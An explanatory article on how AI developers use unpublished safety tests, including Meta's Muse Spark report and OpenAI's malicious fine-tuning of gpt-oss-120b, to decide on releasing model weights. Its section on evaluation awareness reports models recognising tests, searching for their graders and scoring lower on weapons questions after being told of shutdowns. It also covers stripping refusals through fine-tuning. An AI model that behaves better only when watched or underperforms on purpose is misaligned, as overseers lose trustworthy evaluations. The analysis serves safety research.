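# How AI developers use unpublished tests to decide whether to release model weights

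## What it means to release a model's weights

A large language model generates text by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next and adding it. The calculation is mostly multiplication and addition, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them, using an enormous amount of text, until the predictions are good. Nearly everything the model can do, from translating Greek to finding a bug in a program, is stored in the weights. The code needed to run the model is short and widely known, so anyone with the weights effectively has the model.

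Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. OpenAI and Anthropic offer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 this way. Other developers make an open-weight release, posting the weights on a site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. Many developers first test what the model could help people do, including breaking into computers or making weapons, and they keep much of that testing private.

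### What a download gives that an API does not

When people use a model through an API, everything they type passes through the developer's machines. The developer can log and screen it, and can close the account of someone who asks for help with a nerve agent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that once the weights are on someone else's computer, the developer can no longer watch for misuse or enforce its rules of use. Filters, the separate programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content, run only if the user chooses to run them, so even excellent filters bundled with the weights won't stop someone who wants to misuse the model.

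A model's refusals of harmful requests take a little more work to remove, because developers train them into the weights. But anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it briefly on new examples. Fine-tuning can make a model comply where it used to decline, and it can also add skills that the original lacked. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards. They also note that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

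Thinking Machines, a US company that releases open models, accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it cannot treat refusals as a durable safeguard. The paper cites research that traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity, and someone who has the weights can remove that direction.

Closed models can be made to misbehave too. Users get around their refusals with cunning prompts, and some developers sell fine-tuning through the API. But the developer of a closed model can notice and respond. Hardware also limits what a downloader can do. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has nearly three trillion weights, far too many for a home computer. However, anyone can rent servers, and developers publish much smaller models as well.

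### Why a release is final

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered through ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025 and that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have taken down its own copy and posted a corrected one, but it could not have changed or removed the copies people had already downloaded.

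Licences give developers only limited control over how released weights are used. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds such models, sorts licences into permissive ones, which allow nearly any use, and custom ones, which attach conditions such as a ban on certain uses or a separate agreement for large companies. Courts have tested few of these conditions. A developer can use a licence to sue a company that breaks the terms, but the licence doesn't stop an anonymous criminal from running the model.

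The developer of an open-weight model has to find its faults before release, including those that will appear only after someone else has retrained it. With a closed model, the developer can watch for faults after release and fix them.

### From fully closed to fully open

Developers can choose options between keeping a model entirely private and releasing everything. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) examined releases from 2018 to 2022 and arranged them in six levels.

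| Level of access | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | Use of the model through a website or app | Midjourney, an image generator |
| Cloud-based or API | A software connection, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
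| Downloadable | The weights, without some other components | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

The second row describes a way of moving between levels. Solaiman notes, for example, that GPT-2 ended up downloadable. Weights can also leak before their planned release. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Developers and researchers have since developed more careful proposals for staged release.

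Solaiman's main point about the gradient is that more openness makes a system easier for outsiders to audit and study, but makes its risks harder for anyone to control. Some newer services try to combine some of the openness with some of the control. Tinker, from Thinking Machines, lets customers retrain a model on their own data while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company argues that this captures most of the benefits of openness. It concedes that retraining allows more scope for misuse than an ordinary API does, but it can still monitor misusers and cut them off.

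Almost everything that people call "open" in 2026 belongs in the fifth row. Lambert reserves "open source" for models whose developers also release the training data and code, a standard that releases rarely meet. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases, and none included the account of its training data that the formal definition of open-source AI requires. Withholding the data and code hardly affects misuse, since the weights are enough to run and retrain a model, but it matters more to a researcher who wants to know why the model behaves as it does.

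### The argument over open weights

The fullest recent statement of the case for open weights is "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter of 24 July 2026 signed by thirty-two companies and industry organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories want organisations to keep control of their own data, adapt models to their own needs and avoid dependence on one supplier. They expect competition to lower prices. They also argue that open weights help security, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable strength, and because many teams examining a model will find more of its weaknesses than one team would. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, according to a Microsoft count reported in EconoTimes' *Technology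 Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

Good evidence supports the claim about independent study. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how easily refusals can be removed only because they could examine the weights. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release in January 2025 let researchers outside the big companies do safety work on a model near the state of the art. The gains from customisation are often more modest. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, using a model small enough to run on the phone.

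Another argument for releasing weights concerns power. Only a few rich companies can train the strongest systems, and Solaiman worried in 2023 that keeping those systems closed would let such companies control the technology's direction and the values built into it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has since argued this more forcefully. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe, and proposes a balance of power as the foundation of safety instead. But the essay is about access to AI in general, and much of what it promises is a service run by Meta, which the company could offer widely without releasing the weights.

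Opponents of releasing weights worry about who else will download them. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), written for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns of the spread of open models among malicious non-state groups and finds that policy has not kept up. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the developer's loss of control when the weights are published. Thinking Machines gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic reported in April 2026 had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Such a model could help defenders find and patch holes or help attackers exploit systems whose owners are slow to patch, and nobody knows which effect would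 be larger.

Few people in this debate want to publish every model or to forbid publishing any. The July signatories grant that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic, whose leading models are closed, opposed blanket bans the same month. The two sides disagree about which models are safe to publish, and that is partly a question of evidence. Developers have a reason to wait, because they can publish a withheld model later but can't undo a release. But withholding a model achieves little if someone else has already published one just as capable.

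### Who publishes strong models in late 2026

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi series, Zhipu's GLM, DeepSeek, and Alibaba's Qwen. In mid-October, Lambert (2026) estimated in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without two new American models, more than twenty Chinese models would have ranked above the best Western one. The two American models were Meta's Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the start-up Reflection.

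The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, at the end of October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and on 1 December Amazon released Ergo, now the strongest American open-weight model.

How far open-weight models are behind the best closed models depends on how one measures the gap. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a common index to when the open model's weights were released. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind and Ergo was 175. The gap has no steady trend, since Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in the summer of 2024. Mozilla, using other data, puts the typical lag at about four months.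 These figures compare only public models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

The real gap may be wider. Amazon (2026) published results for Ergo and its competitors on both public and private tests. On DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9% of tasks at the first attempt and Ergo solved 74.2%, ahead of the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2%). The closed models led on a private set of software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which the company keeps out of its training data. Opus 5.5 solved 85.3% of these and Astra 80.8%, compared with 65.4% for Ergo and 58.6% for Kimi. Amazon chose the private tasks, so Ergo's lead over Kimi is somewhat suspect, but the closed models' lead is more convincing because Amazon had no motive to favor them.

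Open-weight models lag behind closed ones by a matter of months. When the developer of a closed model finds a dangerous skill in its newest system, some open-weight developer will probably find the same skill in its own model within the year and have to decide whether to release the weights.

### What the developer knows and others do not

DeepSWE is a public benchmark, a test whose questions or scores anyone can see, so that people can compare models. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, such as by turning a software flaw into a working attack. Some developers publish a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which they list the risks they test for and commit in advance to how they will act on the results. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the framework requires action. For example, a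 developer might set one at the point where a model gives an untrained person real help in making a known biological weapon.

Much of the evidence about a release can stay inside one company, as it did with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not advance what freely available models can do. Moonshot then measured the effect with an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the version for release solved 81%. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%. On those figures, K3.1 Pro gives attackers little they did not already have. But Moonshot's previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3%, so by the same test the company was giving away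 far more hacking skill than it had three months earlier.

Which reading is fairer depends on how good the test is and whether the DeepSeek score is right, and the public has only Moonshot's word for both. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison with the uncut version because Moonshot never published that version. Thinking Machines gives them less information than Moonshot does. In its essay, the company reports that its models performed in line with other open-weight models on its internal safety tests, but it gives no scores.

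Solaiman observed in 2023 that developers largely decide how to release their systems and are also the people most likely to understand them. They also have a financial interest in the decision. Open weights can win users from a competitor, and both Meta and Moonshot require large companies that sell access to their open models to negotiate a separate agreement. Closed weights protect the developer's own sales. When a company declares its model safe to publish, or too dangerous to publish, an outsider therefore cannot tell from the announcement alone whether the reason is its test results or its commercial interests.

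## How internal tests differ from published benchmarks

A company that keeps a safety test private may withhold the questions, the model's scores, the score at which it would act, or its reasoning for the verdict it drew from the results. Companies often publish some of these, and which ones they publish determines how much an outsider can check.

Meta's testing of Muse Spark included most of the combinations. Meta began using the model to power its Meta AI assistant in April 2026 without releasing the weights. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes the tests in about 150 pages.

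### Four things a developer can withhold

Irregular, a security company, writes simulated attacks in which a model has to break into one computer and then work its way through a network. It does not publish them. Meta reports that Muse Spark completed none of the ten Irregular gave it, but readers have only a brief description from which to judge how hard they were.

Meta published no scores from its content safety tests, which examine how its assistant handles ordinary harmful requests. It said only that the assistant met the company's standards before launch. Thinking Machines similarly reported, without giving scores, that its models were in line with other open-weight models.

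Meta also set pass marks for the content-safety tests, with competing products in mind, but did not publish them. Without a pass mark, even a published score can be hard to interpret. If Meta had disclosed that the assistant gave unsafe answers to 2% of requests, outsiders still would not know whether the company would have delayed the launch at 3% or at 30%. OpenAI has left some of its thresholds unpublished too. However, Meta published several pass marks in its safety framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. For example, a product built on a high-risk model has to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in BioTIER, a set of 501 requests for dangerous biological information. Meta AI refused 98.0%.

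The reasoning that connects a test score to a release decision is the hardest part to check. In one test, Muse Spark played a scammer and another model played a wary victim. Muse Spark scored 57.3 out of 100, while the best of the four open-weight models tested scored 54.0. Meta concluded that this lead was too small to make large-scale fraud a serious risk. It relied on a cost-benefit analysis by Charlemagne Labs, which built the test, that found scammers have bigger obstacles than writing persuasive messages. That may well be right, but Meta only outlines the analysis, so readers can't check how the score led to the conclusion.

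Meta discloses much more of its reasoning about hacking, so readers can dispute specific thresholds. Under its framework, a model that solves at least 75% of the simple puzzles in any category, given ten attempts at each, must take harder tests. Muse Spark solved 79.0% of one public set. The framework rates a model as high risk for network attacks if it completes at least one realistic attack without setting off an alarm. Muse Spark completed none.

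### What Meta tested Muse Spark on

Meta used public benchmarks, tests that outside organisations share selectively, and tests it developed for its own use. The table shows some of them.

| Test | What the model has to do | Who can get the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Answer multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful for weapons | Anyone | 88.4% in biology, 85.6% in chemistry, 89.8% in cybersecurity |
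| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a laboratory procedure | Anyone | 87.3% |
| Cybench | Solve 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions | Anyone | 65.4% at the first attempt |
| BioTIER | Refuse requests for dangerous biological information | People who ask its maker, SecureBio | 98.0% refused |
| Irregular's network attacks | Complete ten simulated break-ins | Irregular and developers it works with | 0 of 10 |
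| Bottleneck tests | Explain how to get past the hardest steps of a chemical or biological attack | Meta and its consultants | 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological, 12 of 13 operational |

*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) as an example of the benchmarks that safety policies often tie safeguards to. WMDP has become a poor way to compare models. Llama 4 Maverick, released to general disappointment, scored 85.9% on the biology questions, only 2.5 points less than Muse Spark, which Meta released a year later. Human experts scored about 60% on a subset. Meta concedes that leading models have largely saturated the test.

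Meta designed its bottleneck tests to measure more directly whether a model could help an attacker. It developed them with Faculty, a consultancy, and with specialists in chemical and biological security. Together they worked through how an attack might unfold and looked for steps where an attacker would probably get stuck, such as making or purifying a chemical agent. They turned these steps into 44 tasks, and experts wrote a marking scheme for each task that awards points for useful content. Another AI model then graded up to ten answers per task. Meta rated the model "possibly enabling" on a task if its answers earned at least half the available points on average, and "likely enabling" if they earned at least 70%. The results in the table count both ratings.

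These internal tests separate models far better than WMDP does. Of the fifteen chemical tasks, Muse Spark passed ten, the strongest open-weight model in the comparison passed eight, and the other two models passed none. But the internal tests do better partly because they are new and difficult, and a new public test could be difficult too.

The bottleneck results could overstate or understate the danger. The experts also listed critical failures, meaning mistakes that would ruin an attempt even if the rest of the answer was right. They disagreed so much about how to define these that Meta left them out of the results. An answer can therefore earn 70% of the points and still be useless to an attacker, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is. But the models had no internet access or other tools during the test, so a real user might get more out of them. Meta published the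 marks for passing a single task, but it gives no number of passes that would make a model high risk. It judged the risk from the results as a whole, with a second group of consultants reviewing some of the tasks and answers.

### The unnamed open-weight models

Meta identifies the three open-weight models in the bottleneck comparison only as OSS Model A, B and C. Model A did about as well as Muse Spark, passing eight of the chemical tasks, nine of the biological ones and twelve of the operational ones, for a total of 29 to Muse Spark's 30. If the tests measure what Meta hopes, then in April 2026 anyone could already download a model that would help a would-be poisoner about as much as Muse Spark would with its safeguards removed. This is one of the most important findings in the report, but nobody outside Meta can act on it because the report doesn't name the model.

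The developer of Model A can't dispute the result or learn from it when preparing its next release, and a government can't ask that developer what it knew. Other researchers can't repeat the comparison on their own tests or work out how a newer open-weight model would rank against the three. Meta also used Model A to mark every answer, including Model A's own, and researchers can't check whether it is a reliable or impartial marker.

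Meta says it left out closed competitors because the material is too sensitive to use with models that run on another company's servers. It doesn't explain why it concealed the names of models it could run itself. The most likely reason is that Meta didn't want to tell criminals which free model to download, which is a legitimate concern. But Meta also discloses that Model A is close to the best open-weight model available, and elsewhere in the report it compares named models such as Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 on biology and fraud, so a determined attacker could make a short list. Meta could have given the names privately to the developers concerned or to a government body.

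Small errors in reported results are also harder to resolve when the test is unpublished. Meta's text gives Muse Spark's pass rate on the biological tasks as 53%, while its chart shows eight of sixteen, or 50%. No whole number of passes out of sixteen gives 53%. The chart is probably right, since the summary table matches it, but readers can't check by running the questions themselves, as they could with a public test.

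The public also cannot track how results on the bottleneck tests change between versions. Meta updated Muse Spark in July, but the scorecard in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) omits those tests and refers readers to the April results. It does include the published benchmark WMDP, on which the new version gained 0.6 points in biology.

### Are the reasons for secrecy good ones?

The best reason for keeping the bottleneck questions private is that, together with their marking schemes, they list the points where a weapons project tends to fail and describe how to get past each one. Meta ran them on computers isolated from its other systems and let only authorised people use them. Developers sometimes apply this argument to more than the questions and answers, but nobody can learn chemistry from a score of ten out of fifteen. Developers can also share dangerous questions on request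 without publishing them, as SecureBio does with BioTIER.

Developers train models on text from the web, so a test posted online can end up in the training data along with its answers. In MLE-bench, a public test, models enter old machine-learning competitions. Claude Opus 4.6 earned a medal in 52.0% of its attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 40.7%, compared with 15.8% for Muse Spark. When Meta's staff read the transcripts, the two leading models seemed to be recalling the winning solutions in some attempts. A model with internet access can also look up the answers during a test. Muse Spark did this on two hacking puzzles, and Meta marked those solutions wrong.

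Developers have more reason to keep refusal tests secret than tests of dangerous knowledge, at least where the knowledge in the questions is already easy to find. If a refusal test leaks into training data, a model can learn to refuse those exact requests and look safer than it is. Memorising the answers to WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, instead makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so its developer will err on the side of caution.

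A test can also lose its value without leaking. If the people training a model see its score after every round and keep whatever raised it, the model will improve more on the test than on what the test is supposed to measure, which researchers call overfitting. To reduce this, Meta keeps certain tests of dangerous skills, refusals and behaviour away from the teams that train its models. Publishing those tests would let the training teams read them. The rule is sensible, but Meta doesn't list the tests it applies to, and its training teams can already download WMDP and Cybench. Overfitting is also no reason for a developer to hide the final scores after a release.

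Trade secrets are the weakest reason for withholding details about a test. Meta's framework commits the company to reporting as much detail as possible but lets it remove trade secrets. The details that companies guard are often the ones a reader needs to interpret a score. OpenAI also reported results on Irregular's network attacks for GPT-5.4, which solved five of eleven in an earlier version of the test, but Meta notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many attempts the model had at each. The number of attempts can make a large difference to a score. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of Cybench with one attempt per puzzle and 82.2% with thirty.

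Meta ran into a similar problem with CyberGym, a public test of finding flaws in real software. Anthropic had reported 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, using undocumented software around the model. Meta ran the same model with its own software and got 72.2%, so the results differed by more than five points even though the questions and the model were public. Developers could publish the number of attempts or the basic set-up without helping anyone build a weapon.

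### When a model recognises a test

Another argument for private tests is that models may recognise public ones. A model that detects it is being tested might act more honestly than it would with a customer, or deliberately fail questions about weapons so that its developer thinks it is harmless. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

Models' awareness that they are being tested seems to be growing. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put the rate at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some later experimental models. Some models searched for the program that would grade them. Hobbhahn also described experiments in which directly reducing this awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common, and increasing it made such behaviour rarer. These experiments are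 stronger evidence than a correlation, and they suggest that models behave better when they think someone is checking. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, found no spontaneous sabotage of safety research by Claude Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7, but could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a running summary of its results, reports that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen. The model often called a scenario an alignment test, and sometimes named Apollo. It also wrote in its reasoning that it was choosing the honest action because it was being tested.

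Meta then had another AI model read Muse Spark's written reasoning on Meta's own tests of behaviour. Muse Spark's reasoning expressed some suspicion in an average of 17.6% of cases on public tests, compared with 1.0% on tests Meta had never publicly discussed. (Meta's summary gives 19.8% and 2.0%, but the results for the individual tests match the first pair.) Meta also checked whether the model behaved differently when it expressed suspicion. It reports an effect in 3 of 20 tests. Most of the three had publicly available materials, and none bore on dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch.

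In all three tests, Muse Spark did better when it suspected it was being tested. One of them, AbstentionBench, checks whether a model declines to answer questions that have no good answer. Muse Spark correctly declined more than 80% of the time when it was suspicious and less than 60% of the time when it wasn't. Meta warns that something else could explain the gap, for instance if the most artificial questions are also the easiest.

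The figure of three in twenty is less reassuring than it sounds, because the twenty include tests on which Muse Spark never voiced any awareness, and Meta made the comparison on only ten. On two of the internal tests, only three responses showed any suspicion, far too few to reveal an effect. Meta concluded in its blog post about the model that the issue was "not a blocking concern for release" (reported in Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*).

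Meta's main reassurance is that Muse Spark almost never voiced suspicion that it was being tested during the chemical and biological evaluations behind the release decision. The highest rate was 2.1%, on WMDP's chemistry questions. Meta describes these evaluations as internal, but the published figures cover public sets such as WMDP and ProtocolQA and don't include the bottleneck tests. If anything, the figures show that a public test can produce very little voiced suspicion. The model may also recognise a test without saying so. When Meta asked it directly whether chemical and biological tasks came from a safety test, it recognised 33% of them.

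Meta also gave Muse Spark a reason to hide its knowledge by telling it that earlier versions had been shut down for showing too much expertise. Its average score across six chemical and biological sets fell by 3.6 points. The drop was statistically significant in only two sets, both from WMDP. Those are the largest sets, so a small drop is easiest to detect there.

This evidence modestly supports keeping tests private. Meta suggests that Muse Spark's training data may have included descriptions of the public tests, in which case secrecy would help. It also suggests that its internal scenarios may have been more realistic, which would have little to do with secrecy. Apollo's experience favours the second explanation, or at least shows that secrecy isn't enough, because the tests that Muse Spark recognised so often were Apollo's internal ones. However, Apollo has published research describing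 similar scenarios, and a model may recognise a private test that resembles a published one.

### How private testing can inflate a public score

Private testing can also make public results less trustworthy. Chatbot Arena, a popular website, shows visitors answers from two anonymous models and asks them to vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes, and developers like to advertise their rankings. It let developers enter unreleased versions, see how each one did, and publish only the score they preferred.

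*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined how private testing affects rankings on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers, and sampled contests on the site to find unreleased models. They counted 27 private versions that Meta had tested in the run-up to Llama 4.

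Picking the highest-scoring of many versions raises the reported score even if none is better than the others, because any score based on a limited number of votes contains some luck. When the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models, the copies received different scores. If 27 equally good versions entered, the luckiest would on average score about two standard deviations above its true level. In practice the versions also differ, so the developer can find out which style of answer voters like and advertise the version that uses it. The basic statistical point holds regardless of who makes it, though several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and the site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

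When Meta released the Llama 4 weights in April 2025, it advertised a high Chatbot Arena ranking that belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked far lower once the site tested it. Kahn reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores. According to *Life After Llama*, critics also alleged that the training data contained benchmark answers. Meta denied this. Testing a different version is especially misleading for an open-weight release, because users choose a model by its published score and then run the weights themselves.

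Within days, Chatbot Arena's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had entered a customised model, and they promised to tighten their rules. Meta's reporting has also become clearer. In the Muse Spark report, Meta says whether each result came from the model itself, a version without refusal training, or the finished assistant with its filters. Labelling results this way would have prevented the confusion over Llama 4.

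Labelling the final scores would not prevent a developer from choosing which version's results to report. Meta tested Muse Spark repeatedly during training and tried more than one candidate for launch, and a label doesn't reveal how many candidates there were or how the others did. A developer is tempted to publish its highest-scoring version on a leaderboard but its lowest-scoring version on a test of dangerous skills. In the second case, it can avoid suspicion by disclosing every version it tested and confirming that the one it reports is the one it released.

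## Testing what a model can do once its safeguards are removed

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer needs to test versions of the model that it will never release, because tests of the published version can't show what the model could do after people retrain it to cause harm.

Developers were slow to test models with their safeguards removed. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that the makers of earlier open models such as Gemma and Llama 3 estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are useful to someone building a homework helper, but they are a poor measure of what a determined attacker could do, because the attacker will remove the refusals first.

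Refusals also hide what a model can do. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about zero on a set of questions about making biological weapons because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing, it scored higher than human experts.

Worst-case fine-tuning is a test that developers can run before releasing a model's weights. The developer retrains the model for misuse, as an attacker would, and runs its dangerous-capability evaluations on the result. It can reward the model for complying with harmful requests until it stops refusing, and can also train it to be better at a dangerous subject, such as hacking. The scores are meant to estimate the most that a capable misuser could do with the weights.

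OpenAI did both before it released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. It calls the method malicious fine-tuning. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker can't build a comparable model from scratch but can do a lot of further training on someone else's. OpenAI simulated this attacker using the training system it uses for its own reasoning models, which few criminals could match.

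The assumed attacker differs from one who could train a model from scratch mainly in lacking expertise. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At two dollars an hour, that comes to about $4 million, which is within a seven-figure budget.

OpenAI tested the retrained model against the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without it. The retraining imitated what an expert with a million dollars could do. This is relevant to novices because one skilled person can retrain the model and post the result for everyone else, much as people already share models that have had their refusals removed.

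The framework also covers AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI didn't train a worst-case version of gpt-oss in this category because it judged the model too far from the High level for a little extra training to matter.

### What the biology tests found

The main tests consisted of questions that a would-be attacker might need answered, or harmless questions that require similar skills. OpenAI compared the scores with those of scientists who had doctorates and laboratory experience.

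| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Explain steps in making a biological threat, from the first idea to release | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that people rarely write down | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
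| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published laboratory procedure | 42% for the median expert | Below the median |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished procedure | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |

The retrained model did well on questions it could answer from knowledge. It did worse when it had to work out why an experiment had failed, even though OpenAI had given it extra training for that task. This matters because a novice with good instructions will still make mistakes in the laboratory and need help finding them. The model also couldn't read images, which would make it less useful to someone who had a photograph of a failed culture.

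OpenAI then compared the model with a version of o3, one of its strongest closed models at the time, that didn't refuse requests. In the study, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and trailed it on the other main tests. In the model card, o3 leads on tacit knowledge too. The results probably differ because the study used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and the card used the final one.

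The argument relied heavily on the comparison with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level, so a weaker model should be below it too. That reasoning is sound only if OpenAI was right about o3. There was little room for error, because in July 2025 the company had begun treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained model scored about as high as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, when both could browse the web.

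OpenAI wanted to know whether gpt-oss would give people capabilities they couldn't already get from other downloadable models. It first used DeepSeek R1-0528 as the main comparison, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, two other Chinese open-weight models that came out during the testing. The retrained gpt-oss was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, and not clearly different from any of the three on the long-form questions. It was clearly better than all three on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capability of open models but would not advance it significantly. It could be more confident in this conclusion because the two newer models were also strong.

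The comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already do, because OpenAI retrained only its own model and didn't give the three competitors the same tools in its main tests. An attacker could improve those models too, so their worst-case capability was higher than their scores.

### What the hacking tests found

In one set of hacking puzzles, the model had to break into a system or crack a code to recover a hidden piece of text. OpenAI counted a puzzle as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeded. The retrained model had practised on the easier puzzles, so OpenAI reported its score only on the professional-level ones. It scored three percentage points below o3 on these, and retraining had raised its score by less than the margin of error.

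OpenAI also built five small simulated networks in which a model has to chain several steps into a complete attack. No model completed any of them unaided. OpenAI's study reports some success with hints, but its model card reports none.

Wallace and colleagues have a plausible account of why the extra training improved hacking so little. In biology, most of the gain came from removing refusals and from better use of the web. But gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. The model mostly failed for reasons unrelated to hacking. It misjudged time limits, used its tools and hints poorly, and gave up on promising approaches too soon. OpenAI tried several other ways to raise the scores, and none added more than four points.

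Persistence could still help an attacker. If each attempt at a puzzle succeeded with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice, a model that fails once often fails the same way again. OpenAI therefore fitted the curve

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where a value of α below 1 makes each extra attempt count for less. The fitted curve reached 75% on the professional puzzles at 367 attempts each. Hundreds of failed break-ins on a live system would probably alert its owner. Nobody would notice hundreds of attempts to find a flaw in a copy of some open-source program on the attacker's own machine, and Wallace and colleagues concede that a well-resourced attacker might manage this.

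After METR and other outsiders had examined the test method, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level in biology or hacking. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

### How far models have moved since

OpenAI's conclusion was reasonable for August 2025, but later developers can't reuse it. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares leading models from July 2026 on some of the same general tests that OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

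| Test | gpt-oss-120b | Best open-weight model in the 2026 comparison | Best closed model in the 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions answered without tools | 14.9% | 40.1% (GLM 5.2) | 53.3% (Claude Fable 5) |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 80.1% | 91.1% (Kimi K2.6) | 94.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 62.4% | 80.6% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 95.0% (Claude Fable 5) |

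Different companies ran these tests, so small differences in scores mean little, and none of the tests measures danger directly. But gpt-oss failed at hacking largely because it was bad at working through long technical tasks, an ability that SWE-bench measures reasonably well. The finding that extra training barely helped may not hold for a model without that weakness.

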